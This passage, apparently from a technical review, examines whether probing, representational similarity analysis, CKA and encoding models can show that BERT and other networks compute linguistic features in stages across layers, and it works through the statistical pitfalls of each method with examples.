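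The test may also be biased against the pipeline. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that tense and number (singular or plural) are semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed in a footnote that they are arguably syntactic. If the three tasks that test them move to the syntactic group, the correlation without the surface tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.60. That leaves only two semantic tasks, so the higher figure isn't strong evidence for the pipeline. But many linguists would accept the new labels, and the result depends on the labels about as much as on anything in BERT. Ten tasks in three loosely defined groups are probably too few to settle the question.

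### Why average layer numbers mislead

The results of Tenney and colleagues at first seem to support the pipeline much more strongly. Niu and colleagues took the eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT and calculated how well several summaries of each task's profile correlate with the task's place in the pipeline.

| Summary of a task's profile | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
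| Centre of gravity (average layer under the mixing weights) | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer (average layer under the gains in score) | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Unevenness of the gains across layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| How steadily the gains shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline order almost perfectly, but the centre of gravity barely follows it. If the order were a robust fact about BERT, the two measures should agree more closely, although the centre of gravity is less reliable because the overlap between layers affects the mixing weights used to calculate it.

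The negative correlation in the third row is more damaging. Unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a task's gains and a uniform distribution, so it is 0 if every layer contributes equally and large if a few layers contribute nearly everything. The correlation therefore means that tasks later in the pipeline have gains spread more evenly over the network. Niu and colleagues also report that spread is related to difficulty (r = −0.879), with harder tasks improving a little at many layers. So a task can have a late expected layer because it is hard.

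An even spread of gains across layers raises a task's expected layer simply because of how the average is computed. In a 24-layer network, a task with equal gains at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5. If half of a task's gain comes at layer 1 and the other half is spread evenly over all 24 layers, its expected layer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.75. This places the feature in the lower middle of the network, although layer 1 supplies about 52% of the gain and layer 7 about 2%. Something like this seems to have happened in BERT. In all eight tasks, including the "late" ones, the largest single gain comes within the first four layers, and in six of them it comes at layer 1.

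Niu and colleagues say the expected layer is "more of a layer torque". A small weight far from a lever's pivot can turn it as much as a large weight close to the pivot, and similarly, 1% of the gain at layer 24 adds as much to the average as 24% at layer 1.

Their second objection is that layer numbers are ordinal. Layer 8 comes after layer 5, but the three steps between them may not involve as much processing as the three steps from layer 1 to layer 4. Suppose task X gains everything at layer 5, and task Y gains half at layer 1 and half at layer 8. Y's average is 4.5 and X's is 5, so Y comes first. If the upper layers do more processing than the lower ones, we might move layer 8 to position 12 and leave layers 1 and 5 where they are. The order of the layers hasn't changed, but Y's average is now 6.5, so X comes first. Averaging is defensible if layers do roughly equal amounts of processing,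 but the probing results don't establish that they do.

Gains can also be negative, because the cumulative score often falls when the probe gets another layer, though in principle it never should. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the additional layer brings distracting features, which make the probe overfit. A drop gets a negative weight in the average, so the expected layer can fall outside the network's range of layers. If the score rises by 0.30 at layer 1 and 0.02 at layer 2 and falls by 0.04 at layer 10, the expected layer is (0.30 + 0.04 − 0.40)/0.28, or about −0.2.

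For the last row of the table, instead of averaging layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by gain for each task, from largest to smallest, and measured how closely this ranking follows depth. The coefficient is high for a task whose gains shrink steadily from the bottom layer up, and should be low or negative for a task whose gains come mainly from the top layers. All eight coefficients are positive, from 0.659 for part of speech down to 0.261 for relations, so every task improves mostly in the lower layers. The coefficients fall along the pipeline (r = −0.793), so there is still a weaker order, in which the gains for part of speech tail off faster than the gains for relations.

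They judged the pipeline claim inconclusive because the same data would fit a network in which surface, syntactic and semantic information all run in parallel through the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. This seems right, though they had to read the ranks off published charts and had only eight data points for each correlation. The expected layers do differ between tasks, but the difference may reflect how widely the information for each task is spread across layers.

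### Letting the probe choose its words

Both founding studies fixed in advance which tokens the probe would read. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that learns which tokens to read.

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum is that layer's summary of the sentence.
2. A second set of weights combines the summaries of all the layers into one vector.
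3. A classifier with a hidden layer predicts the label from that vector.

GridLoc's weights depend on the sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one set of mixing weights per task. After training, the weights form a grid of layers by tokens that shows which layers and tokens the probe relied on. Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on the same ten sentence tasks, using the 12-layer BERT. They trained the probe with 20 random seeds for 30 rounds each, which gave 600 snapshots per task.

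The layer weights gave much the same result as before. The correlation between a task's top layer and its pipeline rank was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. Repeating the runs also showed that the layer results were unstable. For the swapped-words task, the standard deviation of the top layer across test sentences was 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. Only one of these seeds produced a cluster of sentences that peaked at layer 12. Tense had the largest variation of the ten tasks, at 2.36 layers. In one run for the replaced-word task, the weights didn't settle until about the fifteenth round of training.

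BERT's weights were frozen in all of these runs and only the probe changed, so the variation between seeds isn't evidence of instability in BERT. It probably reflects the overlap between neighbouring layers, which lets a probe settle on one of them more or less by chance. The variation still matters for the order of features, because a study with a single seed could report a top layer that a second run wouldn't reproduce.

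The token weights were far more stable. In almost every sentence, the probe put most of its weight on the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense:

- for tense, the verb, or the fragment of it that carries the ending
- for subject number, the subject noun
- for clause order, the conjunction that joins the two clauses
- for sentence length, the marker token at the start of the input.

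Some of this stability comes from the network's design, because each token's vector persists from layer to layer and the verb's vector is still mostly about the verb at layer 10. Still, the stability suggests that the position in the sentence where a feature is readable may be better defined than the layer.

Tree depth was the one exception, with the probe favouring different words at different layers. On average, prepositions drew the most weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7, punctuation at 7.2 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues read this as evidence against the pipeline, since a classical pipeline handles all parts of speech at the same stage, yet different parts of speech were useful to the probe at different depths. They also took it as a sign that BERT encodes parts of speech, because the tree-depth labels contain no such information. The evidence is weaker than they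 suggest. The correlations between part of speech and layer were moderate (0.48 at most), and prepositions are a small set of very common words such as "of" and "to", so the probe may have responded to those particular words instead of their grammatical category.

### How far apart the words are

Even with a good way of assigning features to layers, the reported order can come from the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the main results of Tenney's group and then asked how much of the order comes from *context length*, the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make a prediction. For a task about two words, such as naming their grammatical relation, context length is the distance between them, and for a task about a single span, such as classifying a name, it is the length of the span.

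They trained one probe per task on all the data and sorted only the test examples by context length, into ranges three tokens wide. In four of the seven tasks (grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, relations and coreference), the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

The order of two tasks can therefore reverse. The following example uses invented numbers and treats the overall figure as the average over two length ranges.

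| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 3 | 6 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 70% | 4.1 |

Dependencies come earlier than entities among both short and long examples but later overall, because most dependency examples are long. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Slobodkin and colleagues found the conditions for it in BERT with these same two tasks. The expected layer for dependencies was lower than for entities in every length range, but the order reversed when they compared dependencies of nine or more tokens with entities of three to five.

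That comparison is deliberately extreme. For a more realistic one, they imposed the same distribution of lengths on both tasks and calculated the *natural direct effect*, a quantity from the statistics of causal mediation:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \Big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid c, t_1]\Big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

For each length range $c$, this takes the difference between the two tasks' expected layers and weights it by how common that range is in task $t_1$. In the invented example, the result is −1 whichever task supplies the lengths, so dependencies come one layer earlier. In the real data, matching the lengths changed the gap between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, which made it more than 50 times larger because it had been close to zero. Another gap shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%, and some pairs switched order.

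Slobodkin and colleagues could put the seven tasks in 196 different orders by choosing a distribution of lengths separately for each task. About 96% of the 5,040 possible orders can't be produced by any choice of lengths, and a careful researcher wouldn't report an order that came from giving one task only long examples and another only short ones. One of the 196 orders is phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference, proto-roles. It still has phrases and grammar first and coreference near the end, and entities have moved furthest. Distance can easily account for a difference of half a layer or a layer between neighbouring tasks, which is the size of many of the reported differences, but it doesn't account for everything.

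The same work recommends that researchers comparing a few tasks plot the expected layer separately for each length range, and that those weighing several influences at once report the natural direct effect. Other properties of the examples may need the same treatment, especially difficulty, given the re-analysis by Niu and colleagues.

Context length is a confound for the claim that BERT's later layers compute more abstract features. If the claim is only that later layers combine information from further away (an integration hierarchy), the effect of length is the finding itself. In the agreement test of Jawahar and colleagues, deeper layers mattered more when there were extra nouns between subject and verb, which also supports an integration hierarchy. The evidence for an order by distance is better than the evidence for an order by linguistic level.

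### Small phrases before the whole clause

Comparing parts of one kind of structure avoids some of these problems. *Derivational Probing* (2025) studies the order in which the parts of a single syntax tree become readable in BERT. It builds on the *structural probe*, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to test whether a model's activations encode whole trees rather than separate labels.

In a dependency tree, every word except the main verb attaches to one other word. In "The concert caused a major stir", "concert" and "stir" attach to "caused", "The" attaches to "concert", and "a" and "major" attach to "stir". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "The" and "concert", and 3 for "The" and "stir". The structural probe looks for a linear map $B$ of the activation vectors under which ordinary distance matches tree distance:

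$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert_2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimize the average of $|\Delta_{ij} - d_B(h_i, h_j)|$ over pairs of words, where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the tree distance. To recover a tree, one starts from any word and repeatedly connects the closest unconnected word until none are left. The score is the share of links that match the true tree, ignoring their direction and type. If the probe attached "The" to "caused" in the example and got the rest right, it would score 4 out of 5.

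*Derivational Probing* trained such a probe on a mixture of layers 0 to $\ell$, for each $\ell$, and calculated expected layers from the gains. It did this separately for two parts of the tree. The *macro* structure consists of the links between the main verb and the words that attach directly to it, here "concert" and "stir". The *micro* structures are the links inside the subject, the object or a prepositional phrase, such as the one between "major" and "stir". The phrases could appear before the clause (bottom-up), after it (top-down), or at the same time.

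The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, sorted into four groups by the phrases they contain, with 40,000 for training. The macro structure had the highest expected layer in both sizes of BERT and in all four groups, which matches the bottom-up order. The results held across five random seeds.

This is better evidence for an order than the comparison of eight tasks. The sentences, the probe and the score are the same for both parts of the tree, so differences between data sets can't produce the result. The probe is also linear, so it has little capacity to compute syntax itself. And because the larger part contains the smaller ones, the order is more meaningful than one between part of speech and coreference.

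Distance remains a problem. In the example sentence, the macro links join words that are one and three positions apart, and the micro links join words that are one, two and one positions apart. The gap widens with longer subjects. In "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the link between "senators" and "avoid" spans five positions, and no link inside a phrase spans more than three. Sorting sentences by the phrases they contain doesn't equalise these distances. Comparing macro and micro links of the same length, as Slobodkin and colleagues did for tasks, would show how much of the bottom-up order remains. The expected layer is also still biased toward features whose scores improve gradually, and the macro links may simply be harder to predict.

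The team gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences like the one about the senators, where the second version had the wrong verb ("avoids"), and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct one. They report that the depth at which the macro structure emerges affects success even when the final tree is correct, and suggest that there is an optimal time for building it. The 12-layer version of BERT got 984 of the 1,000 pairs right, which leaves 16 failures from near-identical sentences to compare with the successes. A difference in timing between those groups is also a correlation, since some sentences may be hard for BERT in a way that both delays the structure and causes the error.

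### Beyond BERT

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two sizes of BERT, which Google released in 2018. An October 2025 preprint version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, titled *Echoes of BERT*, reported the pipeline order in 25 models, from BERT to recent large language models, over eight tasks. If this result holds, it extends the evidence substantially. But the preprint located the tasks by expected layer and centre of gravity, so the objections to averaging layer numbers apply to it too.

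The abstract of *Model Internal Sleuthing* as published in July 2026 does not claim that features appear in a particular order across layers. It covers two properties, word identity and inflection. The curve for word identity falls with depth while the curve for inflection stays flat, so neither feature appears after the other.

The decline in accuracy for word identity across layers varies a good deal between models and languages. In the earlier version of the study, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25 across the layers of models processing Turkish, but only to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Russian. Turkish builds words by adding long chains of endings, so each dictionary word has many forms. Networks with the same design can therefore have different depth profiles when they process different languages.

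The published abstract also reports a difference between layers that a flat accuracy curve does not show. Some of the models compress their activations into few dimensions in the middle layers. Steering (adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does) had less effect in those layers, although probe accuracy remained high.

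## Can similarity analysis reveal stages without a trained probe?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't train a probe, so its results don't depend on a probe's capacity or random seed. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* so that neuroscientists could compare brain recordings with computational models, whose units have no obvious counterparts in the recordings. Comparing two layers of a network poses the same problem, because unit 5 of one layer doesn't correspond to any particular unit of the next.

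### Comparing tables of distances

RSA gets around this by comparing relations between stimuli instead of units.

1. Choose a set of stimuli and run each one through the network.
2. For one layer, calculate the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of stimuli. These distances fill the layer's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with zeros on the diagonal and two mirror-image halves.
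3. Make a second RDM from another layer, or from a feature. For a feature with two values, enter 0 for pairs of stimuli that share the value and 1 for pairs that don't.
4. Correlate the two tables, using each pair of stimuli once.

The tables match in size because they have one row per stimulus, regardless of how many units a layer has. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, for example, uses 118 images, so every layer gives a 118 × 118 table with 6,903 different pairs of images. The brain recordings give tables of the same size.

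Correlating each layer's RDM with a feature's RDM gives a depth curve much like a probe's, but this similarity doesn't necessarily mean that both curves show where the feature appears.

### The feature with the most variance dominates

Four sentences cross two features, number and tense: "The dog barks", "The dog barked", "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barked". Layer 1 has two units. The first is 3 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the second is 1 for past tense and 0 for present. Layer 2 has the same units, except that plural is 1 and past is 3. The table lists the squared distances between sentences.

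| Pairs of sentences | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Number RDM | Tense RDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in tense (2 pairs) | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Differ only in number (2 pairs) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Differ in both (2 pairs) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1's RDM correlates 0.995 with number and −0.41 with tense. If the layer encoded only number, its correlation with tense would be −0.5, because any two of these sentences with the same number differ in tense. The measured −0.41 is close to that, although a linear probe can read tense perfectly from the second unit.

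In layer 2 the two correlations swap, and the two layers' RDMs correlate −0.32 with each other. Both layers contain the same information in the same two units, and layer 2 only rescales them. Yet someone who plotted the correlations would report that the network represents number first and tense later, and might call this a hierarchy.

Regressing layer 1's table on the number and tense tables together solves the problem in this example. Squared distances add up across units, so layer 1's table is exactly 9 times the number table plus 1 times the tense table, and the regression recovers the 9 and the 1. Jalouzot and colleagues go further and learn how much each feature contributes to the distances.

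Trained networks have the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify strings of bits by two features at once, an easy one (a linear function of the bits) and a hard one (highly nonlinear). The network generalised perfectly on both, and its final layer computed both as weighted sums of the preceding layer's activations. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those activations, and the hard one only about 5%.

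RSA reflected the difference in variance. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained only on easy features of the same inputs.

Part of the cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest is largely because a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. XOR shows how large the effect can be. One network could subtract a unit for "both bits are on" from a unit for "at least one bit is on". Another could add a unit for "only the first bit is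 on" to a unit for "only the second bit is on". The first network gives 01 and 10 identical activations, and the second gives 00 and 11 identical activations. Across all six pairs of inputs, the two RDMs correlate exactly −1, although both networks compute XOR without error.

This bias can hide a compositional hierarchy, because RSA is most likely to miss the features that need the most nonlinear steps. A late layer can then look like an early one with little added. The bias could also create the appearance of a hierarchy where there is none if later layers amplify a feature that was already readable in earlier layers, as in the example with number and tense.

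RSA could be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to detect whether a feature is present. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the RDM as a summary of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises. That seems a fair account of what the method measures, and emphasis may matter inside a network, since a unit in the next layer with small weights responds more to large signals. But the claim that later layers emphasise tense is weaker than the claim that they compute it.

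### Maps of similarity between layers

To compare layers with one another, machine learning researchers often use a close relative of RSA, centred kernel alignment (CKA). The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let $X$ hold one layer's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Let $Y$ hold another layer's activations for the same stimuli. Linear CKA is

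$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator takes every pairing of a unit in one layer with a unit in the other, measures how strongly the two vary together across the stimuli, and adds up the squares. Multiplying the matching entries of the two layers' tables of dot products between stimuli, and adding the results, gives the same number, which is why CKA is a relative of RSA. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. For layers 1 and 2 above, the numerator is 3² + 3² = 18 and the denominator is √82 × √82 = 82, so CKA is 0.22.

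Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but stretching one direction more than another does. Such stretching is the only difference between layers 1 and 2. It doesn't affect older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or a linear probe without a penalty on its weights, so they would score these two layers as identical.

Kornblith and colleagues rejected that kind of invariance for two reasons. First, they proved that a measure with it gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many units as there are stimuli, provided that the activation vectors are linearly independent. This resembles the trouble with an unlimited probe, which can't tell layers apart either. Second, they found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions along which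 activations vary most), so the size of a direction seemed to carry information. They also rewrote CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

where $u_X^i$ is the pattern of the $i$-th principal component of $X$ across the stimuli and $\lambda_X^i$ is proportional to the variance along it. Removing the $\lambda$s gives a measure based on CCA, up to a constant. The dominance of high-variance features is therefore part of CKA's definition.

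Kornblith et al. (2019) tested similarity measures on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design and different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one in the same position. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) picked out the matching layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) 15.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.

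A similarity map shows the CKA between every pair of layers. Blocks of similar layers along the diagonal look like stages, but they can have several causes. In a 62-layer residual network, Kornblith and colleagues found blocks that matched the groups of layers working at the same image resolution, along with a grid pattern that came from the architecture. Such blocks would be expected if layers within a group refine the same representation, as Greff and colleagues proposed, but also if the image resolution changes between groups.

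A block of similar layers can also mean that those layers add nothing useful. In a network that repeated each layer eight times, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

However, high similarity doesn't rule out a new feature. Suppose one layer encodes only number, with size 3, and the next layer keeps number and adds tense, with size 1, much as a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. CKA between the two layers is 0.99, so the similarity map shows almost no change where tense first appears.

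Comparisons between networks give slightly more evidence about stages. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar activations in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones. This fits the idea that early layers learn general features and later ones learn features specific to the task. But the comparison doesn't identify any of the features or test whether the network uses the early ones to compute the late ones.

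### When the stimuli create the similarity

Two layers or networks that respond to different features can also have similar RDMs because of the choice of stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the example of one system that responds only to shininess and another that responds only to shape. If the test images include balloons and light bulbs, which are alike in both respects, and dogs, which differ from them in both, the two systems will have similar RDMs. Shininess and shape are then second-order confounds, meaning that the *distances* between stimuli on one feature correlate with the distances on the other.

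They demonstrated the effect with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. They trained one network on the ordinary images. For three others, they added a single coloured pixel to every image, at a position that revealed the image's category. These three relied on the pixel completely, classifying images perfectly when it was present and at about chance without it.

The three networks differed only in where each category's pixel was placed. In the first, categories that were farther apart in the ordinary network's activations also had pixels that were farther apart. In the second, the pixel distances were unrelated to the activation distances, and in the third they were negatively correlated. On images with the pixel, the first network's RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks, even though the first network classified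 by the pixel and the ordinary network ignored it. The other two networks scored much lower.

Dujmović and colleagues also tried a less artificial placement, one that a real dataset might follow by accident. The pixels' positions followed the category tree, with animals and people in one region, inanimate objects in another, and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting network's RDM matched human brain recordings as well as an ordinary network's did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many properties of natural images probably follow the category tree too, since cats and dogs are alike in colour and texture as well as in shape. The result shows that such confounds are plausible, but not which published findings they explain.

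In a layer-by-layer study, a late layer's match with an RDM for object category is weak evidence that the layer represents categories, because texture might produce the same distances. The score can also change with the test set even when the networks stay the same, which Dujmović and colleagues call a modulation effect.

A layer can also inherit similarity from its input. Two images with nearly identical pixels will usually get similar activations in early layers, whatever the network has learned, so the RDMs of two unrelated networks can agree because both resemble the RDM of the pixels. One general way to correct for this is to remove the part of each layer's RDM that the input's RDM predicts and then correlate what is left. If two layers' RDMs correlate 0.60 with each other, and 0.80 and 0.70 with the pixel RDM, the corrected correlation is

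$$\frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.80^2)(1 - 0.70^2)}} \approx 0.09$$

so nearly all of the similarity came from the pixels. Cui and colleagues proposed a correction for the effects of stimulus structure in 2022. Any such correction carries a cost for the study of stages, because a network whose early layers keep the input's geometry on purpose will lose that genuine similarity too.

Having too few stimuli inflates similarity as well. For two layers that each have $p$ independent random units, with no relation between the layers, the expected CKA on $n$ stimuli is roughly

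$$\frac{p}{p + n}$$

The similarity score for two unrelated layers should be 0, but it is about 0.5 with 100 units and 100 stimuli, and 0.99 with 8,192 units and 100 stimuli, the sizes in Jalal-Kamali's experiment. The score is inflated because each stimulus has a large dot product with itself in both layers, so the diagonals of the two dot-product tables agree whatever the layers encode. The inflation is milder for real activations because they vary mostly along a few directions, which has the same effect as having fewer units.

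The size of the effect can still differ from layer to layer. In language models that compress their middle layers, this difference alone could make the middle of a similarity map look different from both ends. A version of CKA built on an unbiased estimator leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem.

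### Same function, different distances

The opposite error is also possible, since two networks that compute the same function can have different RDMs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for linear networks with two layers of weights, where the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel. But the hidden activations become $Q W_1 x$, and the distances between them change unless $Q$ only rotates or reflects them.

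Layers 1 and 2 from the number and tense example can serve as the hidden layers of two such networks. Both networks receive a number bit and a tense bit and output them unchanged. The first network multiplies the number bit by 3 in its hidden layer and by ⅓ in its output layer, and leaves the tense bit alone. The second does the same to the tense bit and leaves the number bit alone. The networks compute the same function, but the RDMs of their hidden layers have a correlation of −0.32.

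Braun and colleagues showed that without further constraints the hidden layer can have almost any RDM. For one task, they found a perfect solution in which the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. When they let networks drift at random among solutions that computed the same function, the RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably.

The task and its data determine a unique RDM if the network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible combination of hidden activations and output weights. These two RDMs generally differ, so two networks that compute the same function can still get an imperfect score. In the example, the squared weights add up to 11.1 in each network. The minimum is 4, which a network reaches by multiplying everything by 1. Number and tense then have equal size, and each correlates 0.5 with the layer's RDM.

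Some conditions favour the constrained solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that random noise in the weights favours the second kind (small activations and output weights). Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to generalise to new data has this effect. Training from small initial weights also seems to help, since their network trained this way on handwritten digits developed an RDM that reflected the digit classes. This may partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues could match layers so reliably. Still, Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden activations of that digit network, which had nonlinear units, into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

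Such reshaping is drastic, and a critic could say that no real network would end up that way. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies a much milder change. For example, four units might each respond most strongly to a different arrow direction, with the preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. The task does not determine whether these directions are up, right, down and left or the four diagonals, and a linear readout recovers the arrow's direction perfectly either way.

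The distances between arrows depend on which directions the units prefer. If the units prefer up, right, down and left, each arrow activates exactly one unit, and every pair of arrows has a squared distance of 2. If the preferences shift by 45 degrees, each arrow activates two units, and neighbouring arrows share one of them. The squared distance between neighbours falls to 1, while opposite arrows stay at 2. The RDM now has a ring structure, although the units carry the same information.

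The effect also appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA (r = −0.91), while the angles had no clear relation to how well the networks reconstructed the image (r = 0.03). The effect shrinks quickly as units are added. In the arrow example, the similarity between two stimuli varies by up to 0.5 with four units and by about 0.025 with sixteen. Training can undo this reduction, however. In some of their 15-unit networks, all the units ended up aligned to four directions. They also found that the CKA of rotated images varied with the starting angle in three standard image models, but they present this only as proof that the effect can occur.

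They point out that Cui and colleagues' correction can't remove this effect in general. Their result applies only to tasks that treat every direction alike. If upright images have a special meaning, the choice of angles also affects the task.

### Designing the stimuli and adding other measures

The best defence against confounds is to design the stimuli to avoid them. Dujmović and colleagues recommend building RDMs from explicit hypotheses, such as that brightness alone determines the distances, and checking which hypothesis fits. In a follow-up, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call for more studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways.

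The four sentences are a small example of a balanced design because they cross number with tense, so neither feature can stand in for the other. Balancing natural images or text is much harder, since researchers have to know about a confound before they can balance it. Cross-validation doesn't help if the confound is present throughout the dataset. Repeating the comparison on a second set of stimuli, in which the suspected features vary independently, is an easy check for modulation effects.

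Using several measures helps with the other problems, mainly because the measures fail differently. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) notes that they often disagree about how similar two layers are. It cites a benchmark that tests whether a measure responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignores changes that don't. CCA and CKA each failed one half of the test. Agreement between measures still isn't conclusive. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that similar decoding can come from small, unrepresentative groups of units, and that standard measures can miss even fundamental changes in how a population of units is organised.

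Another option is to compare only the part of the activations that matters for a task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) does this with two categories, such as cats and dogs. For each system, it finds the direction in the activations that best separates the categories and scores each image along that direction. It then correlates the two systems' scores separately within each category, so that the correlation isn't high just because both systems can tell cats from dogs. A large feature unrelated to the task no longer dominates the comparison. But finding the separating direction means fitting a linear classifier, which is a trained probe, so the questions about its capacity and training data still apply.

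The most useful evidence for claims about stages is probably a pair of curves for each feature, one showing its weight when the layer's distances are regressed on all the feature RDMs together, and the other showing the accuracy of a linear probe. In the sentence example, the weight for tense rises from 1 to 9 between the layers while probe accuracy stays at 100%, which suggests amplification. If both curves rise, the feature has become easier to read, and it makes sense to ask what the network computed it from.

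## What do encoding models show that probes cannot?

Regressing a layer's distances on a set of features, as in the number and tense example, reverses a probe's direction of prediction. Most encoding models predict the activations directly from the features, with a separate regression for each unit.

1. Run a set of inputs through the frozen network and record one unit's activation for each, which gives a list $a$.
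2. Describe the same inputs in a table $F$, with one row per input and one column per feature. A feature with several values, such as part of speech, takes one column per value, with a 1 where the value applies and a 0 elsewhere.
3. On most of the inputs, find the weights $w$ that best predict the unit from the table.
4. Score the predictions on the remaining inputs.

The standard choice is ridge regression:

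$$w = \arg\min_{w} \lVert a - Fw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which matters when the table has many columns or some of them nearly duplicate others. $R^2$ is the share of the unit's variance that the features explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the unit's average. On held-out inputs, it can be negative because predictions can be worse than that.

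Ivanova and colleagues argue that probes and encoding models suit different questions. A probe tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, regardless of what else makes them vary. An encoding model measures how much of the variation in the activations a set of features explains. Ivanova and colleagues therefore recommend encoding models for comparing feature sets, since two sets can be equally easy to decode even if one explains much more of that variation.

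A feature that is easier to decode from a network's activations can contribute less to predicting them. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders on wav2vec2, a 12-layer transformer for speech. At the best layer for each task, the decoders recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible labels. So the team also fitted a regression that predicted the activations from acoustic, phonetic, speaker, syntactic and lexical features together. They then removed one group at a time, refitted the regression, and recorded how much the unexplained variance grew. It grew more when they removed the acoustic or the phonetic features than when they removed the speaker labels.

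The contrast was sharper in a copy of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upward, removing the phonetic features made almost no difference, and the features other than speaker labels explained close to nothing. A decoder could still identify speech sounds from those layers more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

### Splitting the variance between features

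*Variance partitioning* makes this kind of comparison exact. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, use it on brain recordings, but the arithmetic is the same for a network. For two features (or two sets of features) $y$ and $z$, fit one model with each alone and one with both:

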